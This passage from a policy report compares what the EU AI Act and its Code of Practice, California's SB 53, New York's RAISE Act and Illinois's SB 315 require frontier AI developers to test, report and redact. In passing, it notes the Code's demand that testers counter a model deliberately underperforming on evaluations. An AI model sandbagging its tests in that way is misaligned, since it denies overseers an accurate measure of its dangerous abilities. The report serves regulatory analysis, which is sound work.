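- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public, so a developer can comply with Article 53 without publishing any test scores. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice recommends publishing the technical documentation but doesn't require it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text marks no changes to these duties.

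Some open-source developers don't have to supply documentation to regulators or business customers. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that forbids military use, as Meta's did, probably disqualifies a developer even if the weights are downloadable. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, as the accountancy firm BDO notes in *Navigating the AI Act*.

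The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe, even if it gives the weights away.

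### The Code of Practice's Model Report

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model with systemic risk. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that don't follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

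Companies that sign the Code write a "Model Report" before they release a model. Despite its name, this is mainly a document for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. On capability tests, it must include:

- all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human comparisons;
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
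- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had;
- the outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or a justification for not using any;
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

The random examples are a stricter requirement than STREAM's single sample question, which a company can choose for itself.

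A company must give the AI Office the report by the release date, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still explain by the release date why the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, a company generally updates the report at least every six months and lists what changed and why.

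Companies have to disclose much less to the public. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and it can omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

STREAM grades only how well a company reports its tests, but Appendix 3 of the Code also sets three requirements for the quality of the tests themselves.

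| Requirement | Meaning | How a company might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the conditions of the test | Large enough samples, repeated runs, checks of the logs, keeping test items out of training data |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting how the test differs from real conditions |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Giving test data and code to the AI Office, or having an independent party repeat the test |

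Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had earlier proposed the same three qualities, plus "portability", when they found no standards for such evaluations. The Code's version leaves companies a lot of choice, because the methods in the last column are only examples. A company could also give its data and code only to the AI Office, and other researchers then couldn't repeat the test.

Some other parts of the appendix are firmer. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and use methods that reduce the risk of the model deliberately underperforming. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse what they send to the model. This partly addresses the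 problem of running secret test questions on a developer's own servers.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), every developer of such a model must publish a "transparency report" by the time the model is released. Smaller companies have to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

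A company whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company must also publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them.

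The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This makes it a test of marginal risk with a fixed baseline, so a company can argue that textbooks already contain a dangerous answer its model gives, but not that a rival's model gives the same answer.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

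Under California's SB 53, companies don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Instead, large companies send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

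### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies most of SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, but their wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while SB 53 doesn't use that phrase. The difference could matter if New York's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules under the Act, decides how much detail is enough.

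Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires companies with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York has this requirement. The Illinois Senate Democrats' press release *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, issued before the signing, says companies would have to publish redacted versions of the audit reports.

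Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits", but Latham & Watkins calls them compliance audits, which may be much narrower. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework and published its summaries without judging whether its tests were hard enough. As with the audit levels described earlier, what an audit can establish depends largely on what the auditor can see.

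The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and creates no legal duty to disclose anything. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### The four regimes compared

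| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models, with the fullest duties for systemic risk | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, with the audit duty above $500 million in revenue |
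| What they must say about capability tests | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods and samples | Summaries of risk assessments and results, and the role of outside evaluators | The same as California | Summaries of risk assessments, plus an annual audit |
| Who reads it | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public; the state gets summaries about internal use | The same as California | The public and the auditor; the state gets summaries about internal use |
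| What they may redact | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance, with reasons | The same as California | Parts of the published audit report |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

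Article 101 of the Act sets the EU fine, which could reach $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. One violation in California could cost the same company at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its turnover. The penalties in California and New York apply only to companies above the revenue threshold, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not face these penalties.

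### One test result in the EU and California

Suppose a large company has signed the Code and is about to release a model covered by both regimes. It tests the model, without safeguards, on 100 questions about troubleshooting work with viruses. The model scores 44% with a simple prompt and 58% after two weeks of elicitation, while human experts average 50%. Under the company's framework, a score of 60% is a sign of dangerous ability. An outside evaluator, using different tools, gets 63%. The company decides that its safeguards make the risk acceptable and releases the model.

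| Fact | EU: AI Office | EU: public | California: public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's scores of 44% and 58% | Both | At most a high-level description | A summary, which needn't include either number |
| How the testers elicited the 58% | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| The experts' average | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| The outside score of 63% | Yes, subject to any confidentiality agreement | Not required | That an outsider took part, but not necessarily the score |
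| Sample questions and answers | At least five, chosen at random | Not required | Not required |
| Why the company accepts the risk | A detailed argument, including its safety margin | At most a high-level description | A summary of the steps it took under its framework |

The AI Office would see that the outside evaluator's score was above the company's threshold and could ask why the company released the model anyway. The public in either place might learn only that the company had tested for biological risks, involved an outside evaluator and added safeguards.

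California's redaction rule wouldn't help readers much. A company must explain what it removes from a document, but a short summary may never have included the 63%, in which case the company wouldn't have to explain why it is missing.

California prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If the summary said "all tests stayed below our threshold", the attorney general could sue. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to send the state its test results, so the attorney general might never learn about the 63%. The law protects certain safety employees who report violations, and one of them might be the state's best source in this example.

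Many companies publish more than this minimum. SB 53 lets them put the required information in a longer document, such as a system card, and Anthropic's June report gave far more detail than a summary requires. Most of that detail is voluntary, so a company could publish less next time without breaking this part of the law.

### Enforcement so far

No company could have paid a penalty under the New York or Illinois law by December 2026, because neither had taken effect. None of the sources discussed here reports a penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. This is only weak evidence that there have been none, because the sources mostly describe the laws. Many also date from before August 2026, when the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine the developers of these models.

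A penalty under California's SB 53 would be hard to hide because the attorney general has to sue for it. In the EU, the AI Office could request and receive missing test results without the public knowing, since the AI Act protects the confidentiality of the documents companies submit. A lack of published cases would therefore be weaker evidence of a lack of enforcement in the EU than in California.

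Federal opposition could also affect the state laws. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (January 2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face a challenge from the Department of Justice. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

### Are the duties too vague to check?

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised a version of this objection to her own state's law, writing that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments dealt with this by following California's law, SB 53, which is hardly specific about tests. It doesn't require a summary to give the number of questions or attempts, the elicitation methods or the model version, and earlier sections showed that readers can't interpret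 a score without these. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch".

SB 53 also penalises large companies that don't follow their own frameworks. This gives legal force to a promise such as "we will test every new model for at least 20 days", but it also gives companies a reason to avoid being so specific, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate testing".

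The EU's Code also has a lot of flexible wording. Companies must use "appropriate" measures and "state-of-the-art" elicitation, and experts could disagree about whether a given test qualifies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still considered the safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

The objection is weaker against the Code's reporting duties because officials can check whether a report includes five random samples and describes the elicitation, and whether an outside evaluator's report is missing. They can also use the samples and methods to start to judge whether the testing was appropriate. The public in California can check whether a summary exists, but has little means of judging whether it is fair.

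### Are they too costly for open-weight developers?

None of the sources discussed here measures what compliance costs an open-weight developer, but the legal texts show that small developers don't bear the largest burden. The EU exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties, and California requires only basic facts from companies below its revenue threshold. New York exempts universities doing academic research. A small team that retrains a downloaded frontier model probably isn't a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because it hasn't itself used as much computing power as the definition requires.

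The cost argument is stronger for open-weight models with systemic risk, which get no exemption in the EU. The Code requires companies to keep monitoring a model after release and to update the Model Report if its abilities or uses change materially. Developers can't see private copies of these models, so they have to follow public reports and test popular modified versions, which takes work and will miss a lot. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail, but this doesn't make the copies easier to monitor.

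Testing before release is also expensive. The Code requires companies to check whether their safeguards survive attacks such as further training. Few of the open-weight developers compared earlier reported such a test. Because nobody can recall the weights after release, cost is a poor reason to skip it.
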